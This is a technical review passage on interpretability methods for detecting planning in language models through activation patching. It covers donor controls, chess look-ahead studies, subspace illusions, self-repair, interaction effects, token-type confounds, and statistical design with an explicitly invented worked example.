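In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied the same choice in ordinary Wikipedia text, using three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from the activation a model uses to predict the article to the activation one token later, which it uses to predict the following noun or adjective. In late layers, the word after the article was among the map's top five predictions about 90 percent of the time.

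As a control, they repeated the procedure with a randomly chosen token in place of the article, and the map did much worse. In both conditions they kept only examples where the model's first guesses were right, so the difference doesn't come from harder examples that the model got wrong. The words after a random token may still differ from those after an article in type and predictability. The word "the" would be a closer control, because it comes before the same kinds of words but its spelling never depends on them.

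Kim and Lee then tested whether the sound of the forecast word affects the article. They found a direction in the models' word vectors that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. They fitted it on regular words such as "apple" and "banana" and checked it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where it was right in 129 of 132 cases across the three models. Invented words that differed only along this direction also shifted the models' choice of article, so the models can't have memorized the article for each word.

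Next, Kim and Lee used the map in reverse to find the corresponding direction in the activation that predicts the article. Moving the activation along that direction to the average for the other article changed the model's choice in 84 to 90 percent of cases at the best layer. This shows that the direction controls the article, but in a late layer it might do so only by raising the score of "an". Freezing the rest of the network, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would test that. Kim and Lee note that the experiment doesn't identify the exact computation.

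These models are smaller than those that reliably wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's test, but the tasks differ enough to explain this. Kim and Lee used natural sentences that the models already predicted correctly, while Hanna and Ameisen used definitions that the models had to solve first.

### Why the next-token-matched donor needs changing here

Comparing against a next-token-matched donor removes the effect of the next token, which in the article task is the evidence of planning. Suppose a transplant from a run that is about to write "an accountant" raises the rate of "an" from 10 to 70 percent. A matched donor must also be about to write "an", so it might come from a run that is about to write "an architect". If it also raises the rate to 70 percent, the difference between the donors is zero, even if the model chose the article in both runs by planning the noun.

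An unmatched donor doesn't solve the problem. An activation from the end of the prompt may hold "accountant", the decision to write "an", or both, and each would produce the article. The researcher has to split the experiment in two:

1. To test backward planning, change only the representation of the noun, block its direct path to the output, and measure the article.
2. To test forward planning, force "an" in every run and compare the "accountant" donor with the "architect" donor. The next-token-matched donor is valid here, because the outcome is now the noun.

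The second step still needs a control for cue leakage, since the first donor also carries information about financial records.

### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single forward pass, without the engine's usual search. It outputs only the present move, so an effect found on the square of a later move can't have come through earlier output.

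The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have one winning line. They discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of the chess network Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

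The donor was a slightly altered version of each position. Jenner and colleagues generated many random changes to a single square or piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. A patch transfers only what differs between two runs. By choosing differences that the weaker network mostly ignored, they made the patch less likely to measure a simple rule of thumb. A researcher studying language could choose donors in the same way, using a small model or a bigram table to reject pairs whose targets are easy to predict from the next word.

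They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. They excluded the altered square and the first move's destination from this comparison because both would matter even without look-ahead.

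Two further tests suggested that the model looks ahead. One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking just that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 links together. In the second test, a probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

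Chess is still a less certain positive control than the sine task. Solving a puzzle by calculation requires considering later moves, but a network might recognize the pattern without calculating. The weaker network can't filter out every pattern that Leela has learned. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent in the original set, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

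Cruz (2025) extended this finding in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reporting that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this behavior varies greatly with the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They converted the activations at each layer into a choice of move and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. When they repeated the patching, attention and probing tests on these puzzles, they found similar signs of look-ahead, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The late layers had shifted towards safer moves, and steering the network against that preference restored the winning move in 71.7 percent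 of the puzzles.

An experiment that measures only the final output can give a null result even when look-ahead is present and has an effect. Sandmann and colleagues detected look-ahead by measuring the log odds of the winning move, which fell under patching even though the network was not going to play that move. Planning experiments that only count how often the target appears would benefit from also recording its probability.

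### A null result without a positive control

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then chose left, right, up or down. A decoder could use the activations at the last 12 tokens of a stretch of reasoning to estimate fairly accurately how close the model was to a firm decision. Okcu and colleagues tested whether changing those activations would change the action.

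| Intervention | Action changed to the intended one |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with an action | 3.6 percent |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6 percent |
| Replace a low-dimensional part of the activations with the donor's | 0 percent |
| Replace all 12 tokens' activations with the donor's, at the best layer | 20.8 percent |

The full transplant changed the action in 25.0 percent of pairs. If those changes had been spread evenly across the three other actions, only about 8 percent of pairs would have ended in the donor's action, so the transplant carried something specific to the donor. That could have been a decision the model had already made, or a cue from the donor's last few words of reasoning. The action also comes almost immediately after the patched tokens, so the result provides little evidence about planning over a longer distance.

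Changing the text worked far better. When Okcu and colleagues combined one decision's prompt with most of the reasoning from another, the model's preferred action matched the transplanted reasoning in 68.9 percent of cases. Adding a single sentence that named the model's second choice as the correct move made the model switch to it in 62.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how confident it had been. Adding a neutral sentence changed the action in only 9.6 percent of cases.

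These results show that the action can be redirected, but not that the steering method can redirect it. Okcu and colleagues point out that no steering direction is known to work in this model, so they had no positive control for steering. The 3.6 percent might mean that the direction plays no part in the choice of action, or that they added it at the wrong layer or strength. So they don't conclude that the model makes no use of the information at those tokens.

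A researcher could build the missing control from the text experiment by taking two runs with identical reasoning, adding a sentence recommending "left" to one and "right" to the other, and copying the activations for the whole sentence from one run to the other at every layer. If the sentences have the same number of tokens, this is equivalent to swapping the text, so it should redirect the action about as often. The researcher could then copy fewer layers, fewer tokens and finally a single direction, and see where the effect disappears. If copying a single direction still redirected the action, its failure on the model's own reasoning would be much more informative.

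## What patching itself can and cannot establish

The controls described so far concern what a copied activation contains, but patching can mislead even with a well-chosen donor. A network may respond to an inserted state in a way it never does without intervention, or compensate for a state that a researcher has removed. Published criticisms describe how patching can produce false evidence of planning or miss a plan.

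### Noise, replacement and the choice of metric

Early patching studies often damaged a prompt with random noise and then restored one activation at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, the noise method produced a clear peak around layer 16, which suggested a site of factual recall. The peak was two to five times higher than with word replacement, where it barely showed up.

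Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. On ordinary prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on that name, and they attended to "John" in the same way after a replacement made "John" the right answer. With noise, their attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

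Planning experiments mostly use real text for both runs, so this criticism applies mainly to older work. The choice of metric still matters. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the right answer's score, but after the replacement that answer had a probability of only 0.03. Restoring the head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, barely more than the 0.027 drop that Zhang and Nanda required for detection. The actual drop was 0.022, so they missed the head with this metric but found it using the difference between the two names' scores. Counting how often a rhyme appears can likewise hide a plan's effect on a target that is already rare.

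Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of a joint patch was 1.4 to 1.75 times that sum. An effect from patching every layer at a line break is therefore a joint effect of all the layers, and doesn't show that any one of them contains a plan.

The results also depend on which words differ between the prompts. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they changed the repeated name, but found all three with almost every method when they changed the two names in the opening clause. Patching between two couplets that differ only in their rhyme word can likewise show how the model handles the rhyme, but not whether it has planned the theme.

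### The subspace illusion

A researcher who wants to transfer a plan without the next token might copy only one direction of the activation. With $h_r$ for the recipient's activation, $h_d$ for the donor's and $v$ for a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$\tilde h=h_r+(v\cdot h_d-v\cdot h_r)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) showed that such a patch can produce the donor's answer through a normally inactive part of the network.

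Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 4 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, but later layers add its value to the target's score. The donor run produces the target through a route that bypasses this component. The table shows what different patches do.

| What the researcher copies | Patched activation | Added to the target's score |
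|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (2, 2) | 2 |

Only patching along the diagonal changes the output. The donor's value along it is $4/\sqrt2$ and the recipient's is 0, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v=(2,2)$. The difference between the runs comes from the first coordinate, and the patch puts half of it into the second coordinate, where it affects the output. The component therefore appears to carry the target, although the model never uses it that way.

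This could create false evidence of planning whenever a researcher searches for a direction that makes the target appear, because the search selects any direction that works. Copying the whole activation avoids this problem. A steering vector made from the difference between averages also avoids it, since in this example the vector would be (4, 0) and have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small by training it to make the model give the wrong name in the task with John and Mary. In a feed-forward layer, patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. Patching only the part of the direction that later weights read reduced it by 13.5 percent, and patching the layer's whole activation increased it by 8 percent. For a direction in the residual stream, the three kinds of patch reduced the preference by similar amounts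 (141, 128 and 124 percent). A reduction above 100 percent means that the average preference reversed. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because no earlier component can bypass it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject a direction that both sides consider genuine. They use a network with three hidden units that turns an input $x$ into $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, so copying it from a donor with input 5 into a recipient with input 1 gives an output of 5. Copying only the part of that direction that the output reads, $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, gives 1.8, so the test would classify the third unit as illusory.

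The counterexample depends on leaving that part shorter than length 1. Wu, Geiger and colleagues expect rescaling to make the drop larger, but rescaled to length 1 it gives

$$1+\frac{(5-1)\times1}{\sqrt5}\times\frac{2\times2+1\times1}{\sqrt5}=5$$

and the drop disappears. However, the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction through the first two units, because the output of this network reads only one direction in total. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the genuine direction here. In GPT-2 small the layer's output has 768 dimensions, so the test has more to distinguish.

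Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. Patching along the direction in the feed-forward layer changed at most 4.2 percent of GPT-2's predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also object that in a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues see these effects as ordinary facts about distributed representations, not illusions. The longer 2023 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* concedes that such directions are in some sense a "necessity of linear algebra", but treats an effect as suspect if it disappears under the test.

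For studying planning, the practical advice matters more than the dispute over the word "illusion." A researcher who trains a direction to produce "light" should fit it on many couplets, test it on others, and check that copying the whole activation at the same place also produces "light."

### States the model never reaches by itself

No ordinary run produces the state (2, 2) in the example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such states are common, and proves in a simple setting that copying single coordinates will eventually produce them. For example, if the natural activations are the points within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both natural, but copying the second coordinate of (0, 0.9) into (0.9, 0) gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle.

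Copying a whole vector keeps the vector itself natural, but it can still create an unnatural combination of vector and context. In an empty-context transplant, for instance, a paragraph break carrying information about trucks follows a prompt that never mentions them. The model may write about trucks as if instructed to, or it may produce nonsense. Off-distribution states can therefore create false evidence of planning or hide a real plan.

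Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers could detect the first problem. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on any test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model beyond its usual range. By switching a pathway off, they could see exactly which successful patches had depended on it. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

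Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not work as a check for patches that used a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, it did worse than guessing in every model because those patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others did. Trained directions were especially prone to using such pathways. When the more visible kinds were present during training, 81 to 100 percent of the trained directions' successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them.

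In their own check, Liu and Chen limit each neuron further downstream to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measure how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well for pathways that push individual neurons out of range, but not reliably for those that only produce an unusual combination of normal values.

They then applied the check to unmodified models. At most 0.8 percent of successful patches of the standard kinds depended on out-of-range neurons, and no whole-activation patch did. The exception was a trained direction in Qwen2.5-7B that they had kept away from the model's main signal. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successful patches depended on out-of-range neurons.

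This is reassuring about whole-activation transplants, but it leaves the question open for planning. In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80 to 94 percent of the visible cases but at most 2.6 percent of the hidden combinations. The check also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position, whereas a transplanted plan would usually affect a later word through attention.

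### Backup components and false nulls

Removing part of a network often has less effect than it should because other parts compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that when researchers disable the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, a backup head takes over and the heads that work against the right name weaken. One cause of self-repair is normalization, which rescales the residual stream after a part's output is removed.

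Compensation can hide a real plan. If a model stores a planned rhyme at both the line break and the comma before it, and either copy is enough, then testing each position separately would suggest that neither matters, because removing one copy changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this compensation to find the backups, by removing the main components first and then looking for others that have become important in their absence.

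A transplant fails because it replaces one copy of the recipient's plan and leaves the other, so two plans can affect the model's output. Replacing every copy at once solves this but requires knowing where they all are. Using an empty context removes the recipient's plan, but it creates the unnatural conditions described above.

A researcher also needs to know whether other components are compensating for the missing information or only reacting to a disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of a vision model with making a change of the same size, at the same place, that is unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation in that model depended on the block's content, not the size of the change. The same control would suit a removal test for planning, because a large enough disturbance could spoil a rhyme even if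 the activation held no plan for it.

### What one patch at a time cannot show

Suppose patching the line break raises the score of "light" by 0.5. The patch might not have the same effect if the rhyme word had also changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines when an experiment can test whether it would.

Their argument concerns the internal states that the patches produce, which they call the reachable states. For example, two components, A and B, might have values $a$ and $b$ that are normally 0, with B normally copying A. One hypothesis is that the output is $a+b$. Another adds an interaction term, giving $a+b+a(b-a)$.

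| Patch | $a$ | $b$ | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only, B recomputes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| A, with B held at its normal value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Patching one component at a time reaches only states where $b=a$ or $a=0$, and the interaction is zero in all of them. More donors or prompts of the same kind won't distinguish the hypotheses, because they add points on the same two lines. The hypotheses' predictions differ only when the researcher controls both components.

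The untested share grows with the number of components. With two components, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients, and the two lines can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30 percent untested. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 testable combinations, leaving 71 percent untested.

These figures assume that B responds linearly to A. Real networks are less regular, and in 185 runs on three language models, patching one component at a time never completely missed a cubic interaction. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger in mean square under joint patching than under separate patching. Researchers who patch components separately could therefore easily miss a weak interaction.

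They propose measuring it directly. If $Y(u,v)$ is the output score with A set to $u$ and B to $v$, and 0 stands for the normal value, the contrast is

$$T=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

The contrast is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. In the table, the contrast is $4-1-3+0=0$ without the interaction and $6-0-3+0=3$ with it.

Kadu and colleagues first measured the contrast on GPT-2 small's name movers and the heads that normally steer them away from the repeated name. In a typical run, it was 2.6 percent of a name mover's usual effect, and its largest value was 17 percent. Because they fixed the name mover's output in each test, the result shows that the two effects are nearly additive in the final score, but not whether the earlier heads change that output. A cubic model fitted to separate patches predicted the contrast far worse than guessing zero, so it was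 no substitute for running the joint patches.

They then registered three criteria before testing 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates:

- **Absolute size.** The typical contrast had to be below 0.10 logits (units of the model's raw score) in at least seven templates. It was below 0.02 in all eight.
- **Relative size.** It had to be below 1 percent of the range of the name mover's effect in at least seven templates. It was between 0.5 and 0.9 percent in all eight.
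- **Comparison with control heads.** It had to be larger than for early heads with no known role in the task, in at least seven templates, with both groups clearly above numerical noise. This comparison was inconclusive.

The first criterion was easy to meet, because Kadu and colleagues chose the limit after seeing a typical contrast of 0.007 logits. The second criterion is more informative, although the range it uses is typically more than six times the name mover's usual effect.

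The third fell short because the contrasts for the control heads were so small. Each contrast combines four scores that nearly cancel, which leaves little more than rounding error if the heads barely interact. The researchers measured that error by repeating every computation in a different order and batch size, which changed the results by about 0.000028 logits. They required the contrast to exceed ten times the run's own error in at least 90 percent of the runs in each group. All 281 runs with the name movers' usual partners met that threshold, but only 111 of 268 control runs did, since the typical control contrast was 0.00023 logits, about eight times the error.

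The raw contrasts differ by a factor of about 50, but Kadu and colleagues decline to interpret this ratio because one of the contrasts is too close to the noise. Even a clear difference could have reflected layer depth, since the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the others are in layers 7 and 8. Their registered rule required all three criteria to pass, and not all did, so they treat the overall result as exploratory.

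For planning, this criticism limits what we can conclude from a successful transplant more than it casts doubt on the success itself. Separate patches at the rhyme word and the line break can each change the rhyme without showing how the model combines the two positions when they disagree. Patching both at once, using a separate donor for each, would show that.

### When the type of token creates the result

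The words a researcher scores can also produce a misleading result. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) scored predictions three tokens ahead, as a planning study might, though they studied neither transplants nor planning. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each activation 20 percent of the way towards an average, then compared the damage on maths solutions and on Wikipedia articles.

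Disturbing the early layers seemed to harm the maths predictions more than the Wikipedia ones, relative to disturbing the late layers. All five models showed this, which would usually count as strong evidence that early layers specialize in mathematics.

The late layers looked unimportant for maths because disturbing them made the models predict blank spaces, which are common in the maths text. In the three fully analysed models, spaces made up 8 to 10 percent of the tokens to be predicted in that text and under 3 percent in Wikipedia. With the late layers disturbed, the models predicted a space at 70 to 91 percent of positions in the maths text, regardless of the actual next token. Their accuracy on actual spaces rose from about 2 percent to between 79 and 95 percent.

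Several controls exposed this:

- **Splitting by token type.** Only spaces showed a positive effect. For numbers, punctuation, function words and content words, the estimates were zero or negative.
- **Removing spaces.** The overall effect reversed in all three models.
- **Using the same mix of tokens for both texts.** With Wikipedia's proportions, the effect reversed in two models. It stayed positive in Gemma, where the effect on spaces was large enough to outweigh the rest.
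- **Matching positions.** The effect on spaces remained after the researchers matched where they occurred in the text, so it didn't come only from endings such as "The answer is 9".

Repeating the experiment on more models could not have revealed the problem, because the maths text contains many spaces whichever model is used. Li and colleagues also built a warning test that uses only the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The test correctly predicted which of several new pairs of texts would show the problem, though they set the cut-offs for scoring those predictions after seeing some earlier results.

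A transplant could produce false evidence of planning in the same way. If it makes the recipient produce more commas or more occurrences of "the", the recipient's output will match the donor's text more often several tokens later, even without a plan. Studies that score whatever token comes after the next one, as *Future Lens* did, are more prone to this error than those that score a rhyme. Pooling results across token types can also hide a plan, since an effect on a few content words may disappear among hundreds of function words. Reporting results separately for each token type addresses both problems.

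### Driving the output and being used

Even a transplant without any of these faults shows only that the inserted information can drive the output, not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that patching along a trained direction could change "Paris" to "Rome" even in layers where copying the whole activation had almost no effect. They suggest that this explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't store it.

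Liu and Chen point out that an unnatural mechanism may be acceptable if the aim is only to show that an activation is sufficient to control behaviour, but it is not acceptable as evidence that the model itself had planned the text.

A removal test addresses that claim more directly. The researcher takes a run that would produce the target without intervention, removes the supposed plan and checks whether the target disappears. Suppressing "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a good test of this kind because the model still wrote a fluent line with another rhyme, which would be unlikely if the intervention had caused general damage. Hanna and Ameisen ran another removal test by removing noun features before "an".

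An ordinary transplant is also a removal test, because it overwrites the recipient's own activation. Researchers can report how often the model still produces the recipient's original target, as well as how often it produces the donor's. In the animal stories, the model usually still produced the original animal, which suggests that it didn't depend on the overwritten activations to choose that animal.

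Removal can also act through the next word, as in Nainani and colleagues' sorting example, so it needs a forced prefix too. With the prefix forced, insertion and removal at the same position give four possible results.

| Insertion produces the target | Removal prevents it | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the information, unless the removal only did damage |
| Yes | No | The model can use the information but normally doesn't, or it has a backup |
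| No | Yes | The information is necessary but not sufficient, or the removal only did damage |
| No | No | The information isn't there, or it is spread over several places |

The line break in Gemma-3-27B belongs in the second row. Transplants there redirect the rhyme, but in Maar and colleagues' blocking test the model needed access to only the line break or the rhyme word, not both. The model can therefore use information at the line break without a transplant, with the rhyme word as a backup. Blocking both removes the rhyme cue along with any plan, so a test for a plan would need to remove information about a particular word from the line break while keeping the rhyme sound.

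## A worked experiment with its controls

Most of the controls described so far can be combined in a single experiment. The example below uses invented data. It tests whether the activation at a paragraph break contains information about the next paragraph's topic beyond what that paragraph's first token reveals.

### Donors, recipients and the target

The setup resembles that of Pochinkov and colleagues. Each donor prompt asks for a paragraph on a household chore and then one on a named topic, such as monster trucks. Each recipient prompt asks for a paragraph on another chore and then one on any subject, so that no other named topic competes with the donor's. At one layer, the researcher replaces the recipient's residual-stream vector at the paragraph break with the donor's. The model then writes the second paragraph.

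The researcher has to fix the target before sampling any paragraphs, because the activation at the break is the same whichever paragraph the donor run goes on to produce. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to "DONE", and therefore the same internal state, so that state could not have held a choice that differed between runs. In the paragraph experiment, the researcher should therefore keep only donor prompts that each lead to the same topic and first token in nearly every trial run.

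The four main donors form a two-by-two scheme. Each donor's percentage is how often the recipient writes about monster trucks, the real donor's target, regardless of the topic that donor was heading for.

| | Same target | Different target |
|---|---|---|
| **Same next token** | Real donor, about to write "Monster trucks": 46% | Next-token-matched donor, about to write "Monster movies": 31% |
| **Different next token** | Donor about to write "On summer weekends, monster trucks": 20% | Unrelated donor, about to write "Honey": 5% |

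In a fifth condition, the self-patch, the model picks trucks 4 percent of the time. With the same random seed, a self-patch should reproduce the unpatched text exactly, so this is also how often the model picks trucks without a donor.

The experiment has 40 prompt pairs, each with its own recipient prompt, real donor, control donors and target. For each pair, the model writes 20 paragraphs in every arm. A judge who doesn't know the arm reads each paragraph without its opening words and decides whether it is about the target.

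### From 41 points to 15

A researcher who used only the real and unrelated donors would report an effect of $46-5=41$ percentage points. Measured against the matched donor, the effect is $46-31=15$ points. The other 26 points, from 5 to 31 percent, appear even when the donor was leading up to a paragraph on films.

The second row of the scheme gives another estimate of each part. With different next tokens, sharing the target adds $20-5=15$ points. With the same target, sharing the next token adds $46-20=26$. The two parts therefore add up exactly:

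$$46-31-20+5=0$$

Real data would rarely be so tidy, and the split depends on the scale. Sharing the target multiplies the odds of trucks by 1.9 when the next token is the same and by 4.8 when it differs. The percentages don't show that the next token and the topic act independently inside the model.

The 15-point difference is also a fair comparison only if both "Monster" donors make the model begin with that word equally often, which the researcher can check by counting the paragraphs that do. Suppose 80 percent begin with it under the real donor and 60 percent under the matched one, and that beginning with "Monster" is enough by itself to turn 40 percent of paragraphs to trucks. This 20-point gap would then account for $0.2\times0.4=0.08$, or 8 of the 15 points. Shkolnikov used similar checks to test whether models could correctly answer questions about the payoffs in a scenario, and treated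 comparisons between payoffs as exploratory where the models fell short.

To rely less on the two donors delivering the opening word equally, the researcher repeats every arm with a forced prefix such as "Many people enjoy", which fits monster trucks, films or honey. The real donor now leads to trucks in 19 percent of paragraphs and the matched donor in 7 percent, a difference of 12 points. Both rates fall sharply because the recipient can no longer start with "Monster", but the difference barely changes, as we would expect if most of it came from something other than the opening word.

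### Forty prompts, not 800 paragraphs

Each arm contains 800 paragraphs, but they aren't 800 independent observations. A foreign topic will transfer easily to some recipient prompts and hardly ever to others, so paragraphs from the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, treating them as independent doesn't change the estimate but makes it look more precise than it is.

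The design effect measures the loss of information. With $m$ samples per prompt pair and a correlation of $\rho$ between samples from the same pair, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+19\times0.3=6.7$$

The effective sample is therefore $800/6.7$, or about 119 paragraphs per arm. If we treat the two arms as independent, the standard error of the 12-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times0.81+0.07\times0.93}{119}}\approx0.043$$

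The 95 percent interval is $12\pm1.96\times4.3$, or roughly 4 to 20 points. Using a sample size of 800 instead of 119 would narrow the interval to 9 to 15 points and make the effect look much better established.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption that a pilot study could check. Published results from Ma and Rui allow a rough comparison. They drew 20 samples from each of five prompt pairs, and the interval for their best line-break patch is about 1.6 times as wide as 100 independent samples would give. This implies a design effect of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.08. But five pairs are too few to estimate a correlation well, and couplets resemble one another more than 40 unrelated topics do.

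More samples per prompt help much less than more prompts:

| Prompt pairs | Samples per pair | Effective sample per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 119 |
| 40 | Unlimited | 133 |
| 80 | 10 | 216 |
| 160 | 5 | 364 |

The same arithmetic applies to the study in which Pochinkov and colleagues followed a topic across a paragraph break. They generated 64 completions at each position for each of 20 pairs of topics. If the correlation were also 0.3, the 1,280 completions at each position would give about as much information as 64 independent ones.

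Near-duplicate prompts need to count as one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* groups each prompt and its paraphrases into one cluster, which reduces one set of 195 prompts to 75 clusters. In the invented experiment, monster trucks and monster truck rallies should not both be among the 40 topics.

Accounting for clustering can reverse a conclusion. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asked Mistral-7B to predict how demographic groups would answer survey questions, then patched in activations from a prompt about a different group. For each of six combinations of attributes, such as age and party, there were 12 donor–recipient pairs and 20 questions per pair. Treating the 240 results for each combination as independent, Robbani found a layer with a significant effect in four of the six combinations, even after correcting for testing 32 layers, but found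 no significant effect in any combination after first averaging the results within each pair.

### The paired bootstrap

The interval of 4 to 20 points ignores the fact that both arms use the same 40 recipients. A prompt that takes up foreign topics easily will tend to do so with either donor, and this shared variation cancels when we subtract one arm from the other. A paired bootstrap makes use of it:

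1. Draw 40 prompt pairs at random from the original 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each pair drawn, keep all its paragraphs from both arms.
3. Calculate the difference between the two arms.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

Pairing narrows the interval more when the two arms' underlying rates are more strongly correlated across prompt pairs. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.6, the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points, but if it is zero, pairing doesn't help. The bootstrap removes the need to guess $\rho$, because the resampled pairs retain the variation in the data.

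Ma and Rui used this method to compare patching conditions. With only five pairs, there are 126 possible distinct samples, so the ends of the interval are rough. Du and colleagues resampled whole problems because their 290 pairs of solutions came from only 235 problems. They kept the matched donors fixed, so their intervals don't include the uncertainty from choosing other donors. Intervals here would also omit that uncertainty if one "Monster movies" donor served ten prompt pairs.

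### Choosing the layer on other prompts

The researcher also has to choose which layer to patch. Trying all the layers on the 40 prompt pairs and reporting the best one would exaggerate the effect. Suppose the model has 40 layers and the real and matched donors both lead to trucks in 7 percent of paragraphs at every layer. Each estimated difference then has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the largest of the 40 differences would average about 7 points, although the true difference is zero. Neighbouring layers usually have similar errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

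Robbani's study shows how large this exaggeration can be in real data. Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads for the one whose activations best matched differences of opinion between demographic groups. For age and party, the best head's activations had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey data. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

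The usual remedy is to choose the layer on separate prompts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this for steering vectors with a validation set. It first scans every layer at two steering strengths, then tests nine strengths in the nine layers around the best one. It picks the layer with the largest combined gain from steering in both directions.

In a planning experiment, the criterion for choosing the layer matters as much as using separate data to choose it. Picking the layer where the real donor most often produces the target favours layers near the output, where the next token leaks most strongly. A better criterion is the difference between the real and matched donors with the prefix forced. The researcher could measure this difference on 20 additional prompt pairs with other topics, fix the layer, and only then run the main 40.

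Repeating the selection on different random halves of the data shows whether the choice of head is stable. Robbani did this 200 times. For religion and party, the same head was selected in 87 of the splits, but for race and religion, no head was selected in more than 22.

A researcher without spare prompts can instead correct for searching across layers. If the patch has no effect, each prompt pair's difference between arms is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher flips the signs of the pairs at random, using the same flips at every layer, and records the largest test statistic at any layer. Repeating this many times shows how large the best layer's result would be by chance.

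The correction reduces statistical power, as one of Robbani's results illustrates. For race and political ideology, layer 11 had the strongest effect of the 32 layers, with a p-value of 0.066 after correcting for the search across layers. But Robbani had already singled out layer 11 in the earlier analysis of attention heads, and a test of that layer alone gave 0.002. In three of the six combinations, the layer with the largest average shift was not significant after the correction, so choosing by size alone would have selected three wrong layers.

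### When a placebo arm passes

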